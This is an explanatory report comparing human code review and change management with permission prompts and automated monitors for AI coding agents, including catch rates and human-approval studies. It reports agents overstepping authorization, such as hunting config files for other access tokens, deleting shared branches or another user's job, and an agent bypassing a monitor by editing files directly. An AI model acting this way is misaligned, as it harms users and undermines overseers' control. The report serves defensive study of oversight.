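# What human code review and change management teach about monitoring AI agents

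## How software changes and agent actions are checked

In code review, a programmer other than the author reads a change to software before it takes effect. Change management is the wider set of routines for testing a change, approving it, releasing it to a few machines before the rest, watching what happens, and restoring the old version if something breaks. These routines exist because programmers make mistakes, and a mistake in a running system can affect every customer at once.

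AI agents now make some of the same changes. An agent here is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, edit files and call other services. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex often work on a programmer's own machine, where a person or an automated system has to check what they do. These checks partly resemble code review, but how much the lessons of code review apply to them depends on how each process works.

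### A change on its way to production

A programmer who wants to fix a fault in a web service edits a copy of the code and sends a colleague the "diff", a line-by-line comparison of old and new. In *A Roadmap for Modern Code Review*, Yang, Gao and colleagues survey 327 studies and describe the usual loop, in which the reviewer comments, the author revises or replies, the reviewer approves, and the author merges the change into the main codebase.

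Every commit at Google (a change saved to the shared code) goes through this loop first. For *Modern Code Review* (2018), Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues analyzed the logs of 9 million reviewed changes at the company. The median change modified 24 lines and had one reviewer. More than 80% of changes needed at most one round of revisions. The median review took under four hours from start to finish, whereas earlier studies found median times to approval of about 15 to 24 hours at AMD, Microsoft and the Chrome OS project. Automated checks run alongside the human review, and a developer must explicitly override a failed check to commit the change.

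At Amazon, nobody looks at a code change again after it is approved, according to comments that AWS (2021), the company's cloud division, sent to the US standards agency NIST. The comments reprint an article by AWS engineer Clare Liguori. Merging a change starts an automated pipeline, which blocks any commit that nobody reviewed. The pipeline compiles the code, runs unit tests (tests of small pieces in isolation), and installs the result in a series of test environments that call real services. It then releases the change to production, starting with "one box", a single machine or container that serves at most a tenth of the requests in its area. If error rates or delays cross a threshold, the pipeline automatically restores the old version. Otherwise it waits at least an hour before updating the other machines in a low-traffic region, then at least twelve more hours before moving on to larger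 groups of regions. A typical change reaches all regions in four or five business days. Teams also prevent the pipeline from starting a release at night or on weekends, when the engineer on call takes longer to respond.

### An agent's action, from proposal to log

An agent works in a loop. The user types a request, the model proposes one action, such as a shell command, and the surrounding program runs it and returns the output. The model then proposes the next action. The check happens after the model proposes an action and before the program runs it.

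The simplest check is a permission prompt, which asks a person to approve one agent action before it runs. Claude Code long worked this way by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that, from August, a monitor would decide in the person's place by default on most of its subscription plans. A monitor is an automated check, usually a language model, that judges an agent's actions before or after they run.

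Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* includes a case, adapted from the company's incident log, that shows the path. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning parallel lines of work on the code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, built a pattern that matched some of them, and proposed a command to delete them. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the product's documentation, such a proposal goes through a fixed order, and the first step that matches settles it:

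- Rules that the user or the organization wrote in advance allow the action, deny it, or send it to a person.
- If no rule applies, the program lets the agent read files and edit them inside the working directory, with a few exceptions.
- Nearly everything else goes to the monitor.

The delete command goes to the monitor because it is neither a read nor a local edit. The monitor should block it, since the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine, and deletion on the server is hard to undo. The agent then receives the reason and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user.

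In Codex, an action needs approval only if it goes outside the sandbox, a confined area where the agent can run commands and edit certain folders but cannot, by default, reach the network. Nobody reviews what the agent does inside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes an option that sends approval requests to a second agent, which approves or denies each one and gives a rationale. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of use inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which denied 7. After four of those denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

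The last step is logging, which supports review only after an action has run. OpenAI (2026) explains in *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* that it records user prompts, approval decisions, tool results and the network connections its policy allowed or refused. When a security alert fires, another AI agent reads these records and passes its analysis to the security team, which decides whether the activity was a benign mistake or needs escalation.

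### Where the two differ

The most obvious difference is time. A code change waits hours for a reviewer and days for full release, and the delay does little harm. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the median turn in Claude Code, measured from when the agent starts working to when it stops, lasts about 45 seconds. A turn can include several actions. Reviewing each one for four hours would defeat the purpose of using an agent, so the check has to finish in seconds. An approved command then takes effect immediately.

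Then there is undoing. Version control keeps the old code, and Amazon's reviewers consider before approval whether the team can safely roll a change back. Much of what an agent does is just as recoverable, but an email to a customer is not, and neither is the deletion of files that nobody backed up. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by agents of many kinds, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% were irreversible. That is still some 8,000 actions. The estimate is rough, because the company's own model made the classifications and could see little of the systems around each call. (Irreversible also doesn't mean harmful: most emails to customers are fine.)

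Tests, the one-box stage and alarms can still catch a fault that a code reviewer misses, but when a monitor wrongly approves a delete command on a shared server, there may be no later safeguard except the log. Each check therefore matters more for agents, and checks are also needed far more often. The median developer in the Google study reviewed four changes a week, whereas Anthropic says a user of manual prompts faces dozens or hundreds of permission decisions a day.

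A code reviewer mostly judges whether a change is correct, and much of the evidence is in the diff. A permission check has to determine whether the user authorized an action, but users rarely spell out what they authorize. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, collected 143 actions in which three coding agents exceeded the permitted scope of a task. In 132 of them, the rule that the agent broke appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the tools had returned. The benchmark deliberately leaves such limits unstated, so the proportion in ordinary work is probably lower, but code reviewers seldom have to guess at the specification to this degree.

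The two processes overlap when an agent edits source code, because the edit can go through ordinary code review later. Anthropic gives this as its reason for not checking edits inside the project as they happen. The commands an agent runs along the way don't get this later review.

### Accidents and other causes

Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. The first is overeagerness, in which the agent tries to help the user but goes beyond what the user authorized. In one logged case, an agent hit a login error partway through a task and, without asking, began searching configuration files for other access tokens. The second is an honest mistake about the blast radius, which is how much damage a change can do if it goes wrong. For example, an agent might delete a resource that it thinks is a test copy when other people are using it. The third is prompt injection,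 in which an attacker plants instructions in a file or web page and the agent follows them. The fourth is a misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own.

From here on, this report covers only accidents, which include overeager actions and honest mistakes. Code review is a closer comparison for accidents than for attacks, because it mostly deals with colleagues who are trying to get things right. Measurements of how well a check stops accidents may also not apply to attacks. The check may do worse against an attacker who has studied it, or better if the attacks are cruder than the accidents.

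The two kinds of accident are sometimes hard to tell apart. In another logged case, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. This could be a mistake about whose job it was, or overreach because the agent didn't ask. The harm to the job's owner would be the same, so a good check should stop the command either way.

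### Counting catches and misses

Several rates are needed to describe how well any of these checks works, and published figures are easy to misread without them. In an invented example, an agent takes 1,000 actions, 20 of them harmful, and a check covers only some of the actions.

| | Never reaches the check | Check lets it run | Check stops it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 5 | 3 | 12 | 20 |
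| Harmless actions | 490 | 441 | 49 | 980 |
| All actions | 495 | 444 | 61 | 1,000 |

- The base rate is how often harmful actions occur among all the actions: 20 in 1,000, or 2%.
- Coverage is the share of harmful actions that reach the check at all: 15 of 20, or 75%.
- The catch rate, also called recall, is the share of harmful actions that a check stops or flags. Of the 15 it sees, this check stops 12, or 80%.
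- The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is one minus the catch rate. Here it is 20% of what the check sees.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that a check wrongly stops or flags: 49 of the 490 it sees, or 10%.

Catch rates depend on who decides what counts as harmful. Anthropic built its test set of overeager actions from real sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. For each task, Yang and colleagues used a fixed list of objects the agent was allowed to touch. Catch rates based on these two kinds of label aren't directly comparable.

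The proportion of alarms that are correct depends on the base rate of harmful actions. Of the 61 actions that this check stops, 12 are harmful, or about one in five. If harmful actions were ten times rarer, and the check's catch rate and false-positive rate stayed the same, the person reviewing the stops would find that only about one in forty was harmful.

Coverage matters because a check can't stop what it never sees. Over all 20 harmful actions the check in the table catches 12, which is 60% and not 80%. The general relation is

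overall catch rate = coverage × catch rate on what the check sees,

or, with the numbers above, 12/20 = 15/20 × 12/15. The relation is exact as long as both factors refer to the same set of harmful actions. It also puts a ceiling on what a better monitor can achieve: a flawless one would still catch only 75% here. Raising its catch rate from 80% to 90% would lift the overall figure to 67.5%, while sending it the five actions that now bypass it would lift the figure to 80%, assuming it did as well on those.

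Coverage is different from the share of all actions that a check reviews. In the OpenAI snapshot, the reviewer saw 7.2% of actions, but coverage is close to 100% if the sandbox makes the other 92.8% harmless, as it is meant to. An agent can still do damage inside the sandbox, for instance by deleting a day's unsaved work in a folder where it has permission to write, and the snapshot doesn't include a count of such cases. Full coverage is easier for Amazon to achieve with code, because its pipeline rejects unreviewed commits, so every change that goes through the pipeline has been reviewed.

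Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, measured both factors for an early version of Claude Code's auto mode. They gave the agent 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks and labeled the 253 resulting actions that changed something. More than a third of those actions (36.8%) were file edits inside the project, which the monitor never saw. The monitor caught 29.7% of the harmful actions that reached it, and auto mode as a whole caught 19.0% of all harmful actions. Dividing the second rate by the first puts coverage at about 64%. The gap was widest on cleanup tasks, where the agent responded to a missing command-line tool by editing the underlying files directly, which had the same effect but went unchecked. The tasks were a stress test, so these rates are a poor guide to everyday use. The route around the monitor is a more general problem, because a better monitoring model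 would not have closed it.

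## How many defects human reviewers find

In the stress test by Ji and colleagues, the monitor caught 29.7% of the harmful actions that reached it. In two controlled experiments on human code review, people reading alone typically found between a quarter and a half of the defects in a small piece of code. Teams following a slow formal procedure have sometimes found more than 80%. These figures give an idea of what an ordinary human check achieves, but they don't show whether a person or a monitor is better at checking agents, because a defect in code isn't the same as a harmful action.

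### From inspection meetings to review tools

Formal inspection, the ancestor of today's code review, started at IBM in the 1970s. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) recommended a team of about four people. A moderator, preferably from another project, runs the inspection. The other three are the program's designer, the programmer who coded it, and a tester.

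Each member first studies the material alone, using a checklist of common errors and the signs of each. The team then meets, and one member (usually the coder) explains the program until the team has covered every branch of its logic. When someone finds an error, the moderator records its type and severity and the team moves on. They don't discuss how to fix it, because Fagan thought a team works best with one aim at a time. The author corrects the errors afterward, and the moderator checks that every one is resolved. If the corrections affect more than 5% of the material, the team inspects all of it again.

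Fagan inspection is slow. Fagan's planning figures for systems code were 125 lines an hour for private study and 150 lines an hour in the meeting. At those rates, four people need nearly 60 person-hours to inspect a thousand lines, not counting the time to fix defects.

Modern code review drops most of the inspection procedure. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (Davila and Nunes, 2021) describes a practice with no strict guidelines, in which reviewers look at small changes early and often, in their own time, using a software tool. There is no meeting and usually no checklist. At Google, as described above, the typical change is 24 lines long and has one reviewer. The difference matters because the best-known catch rates come from inspections.

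### What to divide by

A catch rate is the number of defects reviewers find divided by the number present. The defects they find are easy to count, but nobody knows how many a real program contains.

One way to estimate the share of defects that reviewers find is to count the defects that turn up later. Fagan describes a program of 4,439 lines at the insurance company Aetna. Teams of three to five people inspected the design and then the code, and found 38 errors per thousand lines. Testing then turned up another 8 per thousand, and the acceptance test and six months of use turned up none. The inspections had therefore found 38 of 46 errors per thousand lines, or 82%.

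That figure can only fall as more errors turn up. If another 8 errors per thousand lines were still undetected after six months, the true rate was 38 of 54, or 70%. The figure also combines two inspections. In a systems project at IBM, the design and code inspections together found about two thirds of the errors discovered during development, so each inspection alone found less than that.

The other way is seeding, in which researchers plant known defects in code and count how many the reviewers find. The researchers know exactly how many planted defects there are to find, but these may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones.

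### The measured rates

The most quoted figure is that peer review catches about 60% of defects. This is the median in *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (Boehm and Basili, 2001), which reports that catch rates across studies ranged from 31% to 93%. The paper confirmed an estimate that Boehm published in 1987, so much of the evidence is older than modern review tools. *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist-based and Ad Hoc Code Reading Techniques* (Akinola and Osofisan, 2009) cites two similar summaries, one with a range of 20% to 93% and one with an average of 57% for inspections of code and design documents.

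The range is so wide that the average is of little use for predicting how a particular team will do. Boehm and Basili attribute the variation to the number and type of reviews, the size and complexity of the system, and how many of its defects are easier to find by running the program.

Akinola and Osofisan also ran their own experiment. They planted 18 errors in a 156-line Java program for matrix arithmetic and gave it to 20 final-year computer science students in Nigeria. Ten students had a checklist and ten read "ad hoc", meaning without guidance. Based on individual scores, the ad hoc readers found an average of 46% of the errors and the checklist readers found 33%. The published figures of 43% and 35% are averages over artificial teams of different sizes. The best student found 11 errors and the two weakest found 4 each.

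The students reported false defects as well. The ad hoc readers made 82 correct reports and 30 wrong ones, and the checklist readers made 60 and 29. So roughly three reports in ten were mistaken. (This isn't a false-positive rate, which would need a count of the harmless places where a student could have raised an alarm.)

Spadini, Palomba and colleagues tested a more experienced group in *Test-Driven Code Review* (2019). The 92 participants, most of them working developers, did more than 150 reviews of two small changes to an open-source game. Each change contained four or five bugs, mostly planted, and some flaws that made the code harder to maintain. Reviewers found 28% to 33% of the bugs in the production code, the part that runs for users. They spent only about five to seven minutes on each review.

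| Study | Reviewers and material | How the researchers counted the defects present | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fagan | Teams of three to five, inspecting design and then code | Inspections, later testing and six months of use | 82% |
| Boehm and Basili | Summary of many studies of peer review | Varies | 31% to 93%, median about 60% |
| Akinola and Osofisan | 20 students reading alone | 18 planted errors | 46% without a checklist, 33% with one |
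| Spadini and colleagues | 92 mostly professional developers reading alone | Four or five bugs per change, mostly planted | 28% to 33% in production code |

Detection rates were probably lower in the experiments because people read unfamiliar code alone, for minutes rather than hours. A colleague who knows the project should do better. But the participants knew the experiment was about finding defects, and Spadini and colleagues deliberately included more bugs than real changes contain. Reviewers at work mostly see changes with nothing wrong, so they may read less suspiciously. I think 60% is a reasonable guess for the share of defects a careful inspection finds, with one person's quick look finding well below that.

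Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues (2015), in *Investigating Code Review Quality*, examined 28,127 reviews of changes to Mozilla's Firefox browser and related projects. They attributed each bug to the earlier commits that had last touched the lines changed by its fix, and estimated that 54% of the reviews had missed a bug. That is a share of approved changes, whereas a miss rate is a share of defects, and the two can differ a lot. If a change has three defects and a reviewer has a 60% chance of catching each, at least one gets through 78% of the time. The 54% is probably also too high, because Mozilla's tracker doesn't distinguish bugs from requests for new features.

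### What reviewers comment on

*Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*, a 2015 paper by Microsoft researchers Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, reports as part of its evidence that only about 15% of review comments indicate a possible defect. Entropic Thoughts' *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* correctly objects that this has no bearing on how many defects reviewers detect. Suppose reviewers write 100 comments and 15 of them point to real defects. The reviewers caught 75% of the defects if the changes contained 20, but only 25% if they contained 60.

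If each review had four comments, and each comment had an independent 15% chance of being about a defect, 48% of reviews would have at least one defect comment. The blog post puts the share at more than half. That doesn't quite follow from an average of 0.6 defect comments per review, because some reviews would have several and others none. Even 48% would be a lot of reviews with a possible defect.

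Most of what reviewers find has no effect on what the program does. Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, classified 388 defects from nine industrial reviews and 371 from 23 student reviews, counting anything the review team agreed was a departure from good quality. About 75% of these defects made the code harder to understand or modify but didn't affect the software's visible function. The paper also cites an earlier study by Siy and Votta of 130 inspection sessions, in which 18% of the findings were faults that would make the system fail, 60% concerned maintainability, and 22% were false alarms.

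Like Microsoft's 15%, these proportions are not catch rates. They do show that a study that counts confusing variable names as defects will report far more defects than one that counts only failures, and Mäntylä and Lassenius warn that definitions vary from study to study. Finding maintainability problems is useful when people will work on the code for years, but it matters little for a shell command that an agent runs once, where only the command's effect matters. Checking an agent's commands therefore resembles only the smaller part of a code reviewer's work, which is checking what the code does.

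### Whether reviewed code fails less

Yang and colleagues' survey cites a finding that unreviewed commits are twice as likely to introduce defects as reviewed ones. If both groups were equally faulty before review, then review removed the defects from roughly half of the faulty commits it covered. But developers don't choose at random which commits go without review, so the two groups probably weren't equally faulty beforehand.

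McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014), in *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, tried to allow for such differences. They studied four releases of three open-source projects, Qt, VTK and ITK, and counted the defects that developers fixed in each component in the six months after release. They then fitted regression models relating this count to the component's review history, controlling for factors such as its size, its earlier defects and the number of people who had worked on it.

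The share of reviewed changes, which the study calls "review coverage", helped explain later defects in two of the four releases. This share counts all changes, not only harmful ones. Some fully reviewed components still had later defects. In the Qt 5.0.0 release, every change had been reviewed in 87% of the components with later defects, compared with 90% of all components.

McIntosh and colleagues then examined how much reviewers had participated in fully reviewed components. Components with many changes approved without any discussion had more defects in all three releases they could analyze. Where at least 84% of the changes had been approved by the developers who wrote them, the model for Qt 5.0.0 estimated five additional defects.

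These results haven't held up well. In *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020), Krutauz, Dey and colleagues repeated the analysis on the Qt data and added Google's Chrome browser. Many of the measures are correlated, so an analyst has to choose which to keep in the model, and the apparent effect of review changed with that choice. Models without review measures fitted the data as well or better. McIntosh, whom they consulted, agreed that review measures were unlikely to explain more than the traditional ones.

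They also fitted Bayesian networks, which represent which measures depend directly on which others, and found no direct link from review to later defects. Files with many past bugs tended to have more changes made without discussion and more future bugs, so their bug history could account for both.

*A Study of the Quality-Impacting Practices of Modern Code Review* (Shimagaki, Kamei and colleagues, 2016) found that the earlier measures of coverage and participation didn't predict which components would have defects at Sony Mobile. In interviews, developers explained that much of the discussion took place face to face, where the review tool couldn't record it. Components had fewer defects if more of their code came from inside the company and if authors revised their changes more during review. They had more defects if authors were often the only people to test their own changes.

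These results mean that a record of approval is weak evidence that a change is safe, not that review fails to catch defects. Nearly all the components in the Qt data had been reviewed, which leaves little to compare, and a tool's log records that somebody approved a change but not how carefully they read it. A log of approved agent actions has the same weakness. The Sony result on testing is also relevant to agents, which often write and run the tests for their own code. A reviewer should be able to see whether anyone else has tested the change.

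### Size, speed and time on task

Several features of a review seem to affect the share of defects reviewers catch. None of the studies below involved agents, so their implications for how to show an agent's work to a reviewer are inferences.

The usual advice on the size of a change comes from a study at Cisco. Smart Bear, which sold the review tool, described the study in an article for CM Crossroads. Over ten months ending in 2006, 50 developers carried out 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines of code. The number of defects found per thousand lines dropped sharply for changes of more than 200 lines. Smart Bear recommended 200 lines as a good limit and 400 as the absolute maximum.

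The vendor has an interest in the result, and its measure, defects found per thousand lines, depends on how many defects the code contains as well as on the share that reviewers catch. Large changes may include imported or repetitive code with fewer defects, so reviewers could find fewer per line even if they read just as well. The Mozilla data point the same way as Cisco's, since Kononenko and colleagues found that reviewers of larger changes were more likely to miss a bug. But larger changes also have more room for bugs, and only an experiment that varied size alone could separate that effect from worse reviewing.

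It still seems sensible to keep an agent's changes small, because an agent can split them with little effort and a reviewer is unlikely to read a thousand lines as closely as a hundred. An agent that renames a function throughout a project and also fixes a bug should submit the two changes separately. Otherwise the reviewer has to find a three-line fix among hundreds of lines that only change the name.

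Smart Bear's limit for reading speed was 400 to 500 lines an hour, about three times Fagan's pace for systems code. Its article concludes that above 1,000 lines an hour, the reviewer probably isn't looking at the code at all. Individual scores in the Nigerian experiment offer some support for slower reading. The fastest ad hoc reader took 31 minutes and found 5 errors, while the slowest took 98 minutes and found 11. Time and errors found had a correlation of almost 0.6 within each group of ten. However, the groups were small, and the more diligent students may have been better reviewers as well as slower ones.

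A tool for reviewing agents' work could use speed as a warning sign. If someone approves a 300-line change after ten seconds, the approval shouldn't count as a review, and the tool could return the change for another look or send it to someone else.

Fagan advised at most two sessions a day, each no longer than two hours, because most teams found fewer errors after two hours and recovered once they had done something else. Smart Bear's limit of 60 to 90 minutes has less support than it seems to. The article gets one hour by dividing its maximum size of 400 lines by its maximum speed of 400 lines an hour, and then relies on general knowledge about concentration. Both limits are a reason to review an agent's work in short sittings rather than all at once at the end of the day.

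### File order and scattered defects

Review tools commonly list files alphabetically, and many developers read them in that order. Spadini and colleagues tested whether order matters by showing some participants the tests first and others the production code first. Both groups could switch freely between the two.

Reviewers who saw the tests first found 40% of the bugs in the tests, compared with 17% for those who saw the production code first. The test-first reviewers found 28% of the bugs in the production code and the others found 33%, a difference that could easily be chance. But the test-first reviewers found only 8% of the maintainability problems in the production code, compared with 21% for the others. Starting with the tests mostly shifted reviewers' attention from the production code to the tests, and the reviews took about the same time.

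Reviewers pay more attention to what they see first, so the changes that could do the most damage should be at the top. In an agent's session, a deletion or a change to shared infrastructure should come first, even if the agent made it last and the file comes last alphabetically. Reviewing tests first has a further drawback if the agent wrote them, because the tests may rest on the same misunderstanding as the code.

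Some defects are hard to see because each part of the code looks correct on its own. For example, one file might store a delay in seconds while another reads it as minutes. To notice the mismatch, a reviewer has to remember the first file while reading the second. Spadini and colleagues cite an argument by Baum and colleagues that a better order of files would reduce this mental load. The Mozilla results are consistent with this idea, because reviewers missed bugs more often in changes that touched more files, even after controlling for the number of lines. This is only an association, and changes across many files may also be harder to write correctly.

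This difficulty is greater with agent actions. In the deleted-branches case described earlier, the agent built a search pattern in one step and used it in a later one. A reviewer who sees only the final command can't tell which branches it will delete. The approval screen should list those branches, with their owners if possible, so the reviewer doesn't have to reconstruct the list from memory.

The same applies to faults that only show when a program runs. Boehm and Basili mention that testing catches concurrency defects, in which two processes interfere with each other, better than reading does. If a command has a "dry run" option, which reports what the command would do without doing it, that report is likely to help a reviewer more than the command itself.

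### Checklists and reading instructions

Fagan considered checklists essential because, in his experience, people have to learn what to look for. The Nigerian experiment doesn't support this view. Akinola and Osofisan concluded that checklists made no significant difference, but they compared only four team averages from each group. The same kind of test on the 20 individual scores shows a significant difference (p ≈ 0.005). Students without a checklist found 8.2 errors on average, and those with one found 6.0.

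The students with a checklist may have found less because they stopped sooner, after an average of 42 minutes compared with 59 for the others, so the result doesn't prove that checklists do harm. They may have stopped sooner because a person who has ticked every item feels finished. Akinola and Osofisan write that checklist questions are often too general to help and that, because the questions come from past defects, they can lead readers to overlook new kinds.

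Giving reviewers more specific instructions may help them find more defects. In perspective-based reading, each reviewer reads the material from one point of view, such as a tester's or a user's. Boehm and Basili report that such reviews catch 35% more defects than undirected ones. The increase is relative, so a team that would have caught 40% of defects would now catch 54%. The size of the gain is uncertain, because Spadini and colleagues note that attempts to replicate the benefits of an earlier, related technique had mixed results.

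Asking a reviewer whether an agent's command is safe is like asking the vague checklist question "Is the code correct?" A question whose answer the reviewer has to look up would probably work better, such as who else uses the database that the command would delete. The question should depend on the action, because people are likely to tick boxes without reading them if the same list appears every time.

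### Notes already on the change

In about 15% of the Cisco reviews, the authors had added notes to guide the reviewer through the change. Reviewers found hardly any defects in these reviews. Smart Bear's article offers two opposite explanations. Writing the notes may have led the authors to notice and fix their own mistakes, leaving fewer to find. Or reading the notes may have led reviewers to check only whether the code matched the description.

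Smart Bear read 300 of the annotated reviews and favored the first explanation, because many reviewers had argued with the notes or looked at other parts of the code. That is some evidence that they were paying attention, but it doesn't show how many defects they missed. Finding that out would require following the changes after release. This is the denominator problem again, because a review that finds nothing looks the same whether the code is clean or the reviewer wasn't paying attention.

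The second explanation is the greater worry with agents. A language model can produce a fluent account of its work even when the work is wrong, and a reviewer who reads that account first may check the code against the agent's idea of the task rather than the user's. It would be safer to show reviewers the user's original request and the actual effects before the agent's explanation.

Comments from other people may be more useful than the author's. At Mozilla, reviewers were less likely to miss bugs when more developers joined the discussion. But in two of the four datasets, more comments by reviewers were associated with more missed bugs, perhaps because troublesome changes attract more comments. A later section covers how much a second reviewer adds.

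### Who does the review

Knowing the code seems to help reviewers a lot. According to the Microsoft paper, as quoted by Entropic Thoughts, code authors judged 33% of comments useful when the reviewer had never worked with that part of the code. By the reviewer's third review of the same part, the figure was about 67%, and by the fourth it had reached the project's long-term average. These figures measure how many comments were useful, not how many defects reviewers caught.

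General experience is less consistently linked to finding defects. At Mozilla, reviewers who had completed more reviews missed fewer bugs. In the experiment by Spadini and colleagues, where the code was new to everyone, years of professional work made no significant difference to the share of bugs found. Developers with more years of work found fewer maintainability problems, possibly because they concentrated on bugs.

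At Mozilla, reviewers with more requests waiting were also more likely to miss a bug. All these effects are modest, since the statistical models explained only 12% to 17% of the variation in whether a review missed a bug.

Review can also fail where nearly everyone lacks the relevant knowledge. Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) point out that review is effective at finding security vulnerabilities, yet many open-source projects that require it still have a large number of them after release.

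The person who approves an agent's action is usually whoever typed the request, which is convenient, but that person may not know the system well. For example, a programmer who asks an agent to free up space on a computing cluster may not know whose jobs are running there. When an action affects something that belongs to another team, the approval request should go to someone on that team who doesn't already have too many waiting.

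## How well people catch dangerous agent actions

People often get a permission prompt while they are busy with something else. In a controlled study that Anthropic published in August 2026, people in this position stopped about one dangerous command in seven. Lone code reviewers in the experiments above found between a quarter and a half of the defects. Carelessness explains only part of the gap.

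### One dangerous prompt per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what it presented as a coding study. They worked in a test environment rather than in their own code. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the prompt did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation concerned permission prompts.

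The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Their refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated monitor, discussed in the next section, blocked 89% of the same commands.

Fatigue probably explains some of that drop. But testers who read every prompt closely may also get through fewer of them, so the people who reached 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start. Testing the same person early and late would separate the two explanations, but each tester saw only one dangerous command. Testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so fatigue can't be the main reason the overall catch rate is so low.

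### Which way the figure could be wrong

Several features of the study probably made the testers do worse than users do in their own work. They had nothing of their own at stake, and they may have assumed, correctly, that nobody would let them destroy anything real. They were also new to the environment, so they didn't know which folders and servers mattered. They may have been less skilled than typical users, too, but their experience is unclear because the article calls them "professional testers" and Anthropic's chart calls them "paid developers". Finally, each person saw only one dangerous command, so nobody could learn from a mistake, whereas someone who has approved a disastrous deletion presumably reads the next prompt more carefully.

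Other features probably helped the testers do better. The commands were clearly dangerous, whereas the overeager actions in Anthropic's incident log tend to look like reasonable steps toward the user's goal. Most users also probably see dangerous commands far less often than once per session, and people are more likely to miss rare things. Knowing about the evaluation may also have made the testers more careful, although they may have directed that care at checking the code.

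Anthropic also had a commercial reason to choose a setting in which human review would look bad, since the result appeared in the announcement that made its own monitor the default. An outside vendor recorded the approvals, which guards against miscounting but not against a favorable design. The article also omits the commands themselves and the share of harmless prompts that testers refused. Without that share, we can't rule out that some of the 143 refusals had nothing to do with the danger. Users of the product refuse about 3% of prompts, so the testers probably did react to the danger, but weakly.

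Some of these biases raise the estimate and others lower it, and nobody has measured by how much. The true rate among users working on their own projects could plausibly be 5% or 30%, but 80% would be surprising.

### Other tests of human approvers

No independent team appears to have repeated this design. The programmer Simon Willison, writing a day after the announcement, readily accepted that a monitor works better than constantly asking people to confirm actions. He asked for independent confirmation of the company's prompt injection results, but not of this study.

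In three other tests, people also approved or denied an agent's actions, and catch rates were much higher in all three. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. In one group, 34 people each decided on 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned tasks. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, collected 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players judge a coding agent's commands under time pressure. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 decisions each, using four prompt designs.

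| Test | Who decided | Dangerous or unauthorized prompts | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers doing coding tasks | One per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 20 volunteers with a conventional prompt | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Yan | 34 people from outside software | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Wauters | Players in about 40,000 games | About 34% | About two thirds |

Some of the misses in Yan's study were disagreements about what counts as overreach. The assistant offered to call the airport to confirm a flight, which wasn't part of the task, and 30 of the 34 people let it. Excluding that action, the group blocked 68% of the overreach.

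The game results are harder to excuse, because players approved 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the machine, and 7% of players approved every prompt they saw. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking at most a fifth of the safe commands. Many of the game's threats were attacks, as were the unsafe requests in the study by Hossain and colleagues, so neither result directly measures how people handle accidents.

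In all three tests, at least a third of the prompts were bad and the participants' only job was to judge them, while Anthropic's testers were trying to get code written. The higher figures are a fair guide to how well people catch bad prompts when they are looking for them, but developers seldom are when they get a permission prompt.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic, up from the 93% that the company reported in March 2026. This rate doesn't show whether users read the prompts or catch the harmful ones. If 10 prompts in 10,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all prompts. Users who approve 97% would refuse 300, which could include all ten harmful prompts or none. A high approval rate doesn't have to come from boredom, since the automated reviewer that Trębacz and colleagues describe approves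 99.1% of the requests it receives.

The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for their approval before starting work. This suggests that they do read plans, but the figure isn't a catch rate either. People reject a plan because they would rather do the job another way, and a multi-step plan contains more to disagree with than a single command.

Surveying developers gives better evidence of inattention. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents about seven types of action. Almost two thirds (64%) often approved at least one type without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Users who carefully reviewed most of the agent's code weren't reliably more careful about approving actions. Among them,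 61% often approved at least one type without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could be chance.

Wu and colleagues point out that skipping review can be reasonable when an action is familiar or low-risk. But developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to skip it than those who didn't (70% against 43%). This association persisted after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so heavy use, which could lead people both to hear of more incidents and to approve more actions, probably doesn't fully explain it. Warning developers is therefore unlikely to be enough. The data are self-reports from a volunteer sample, so the pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages.

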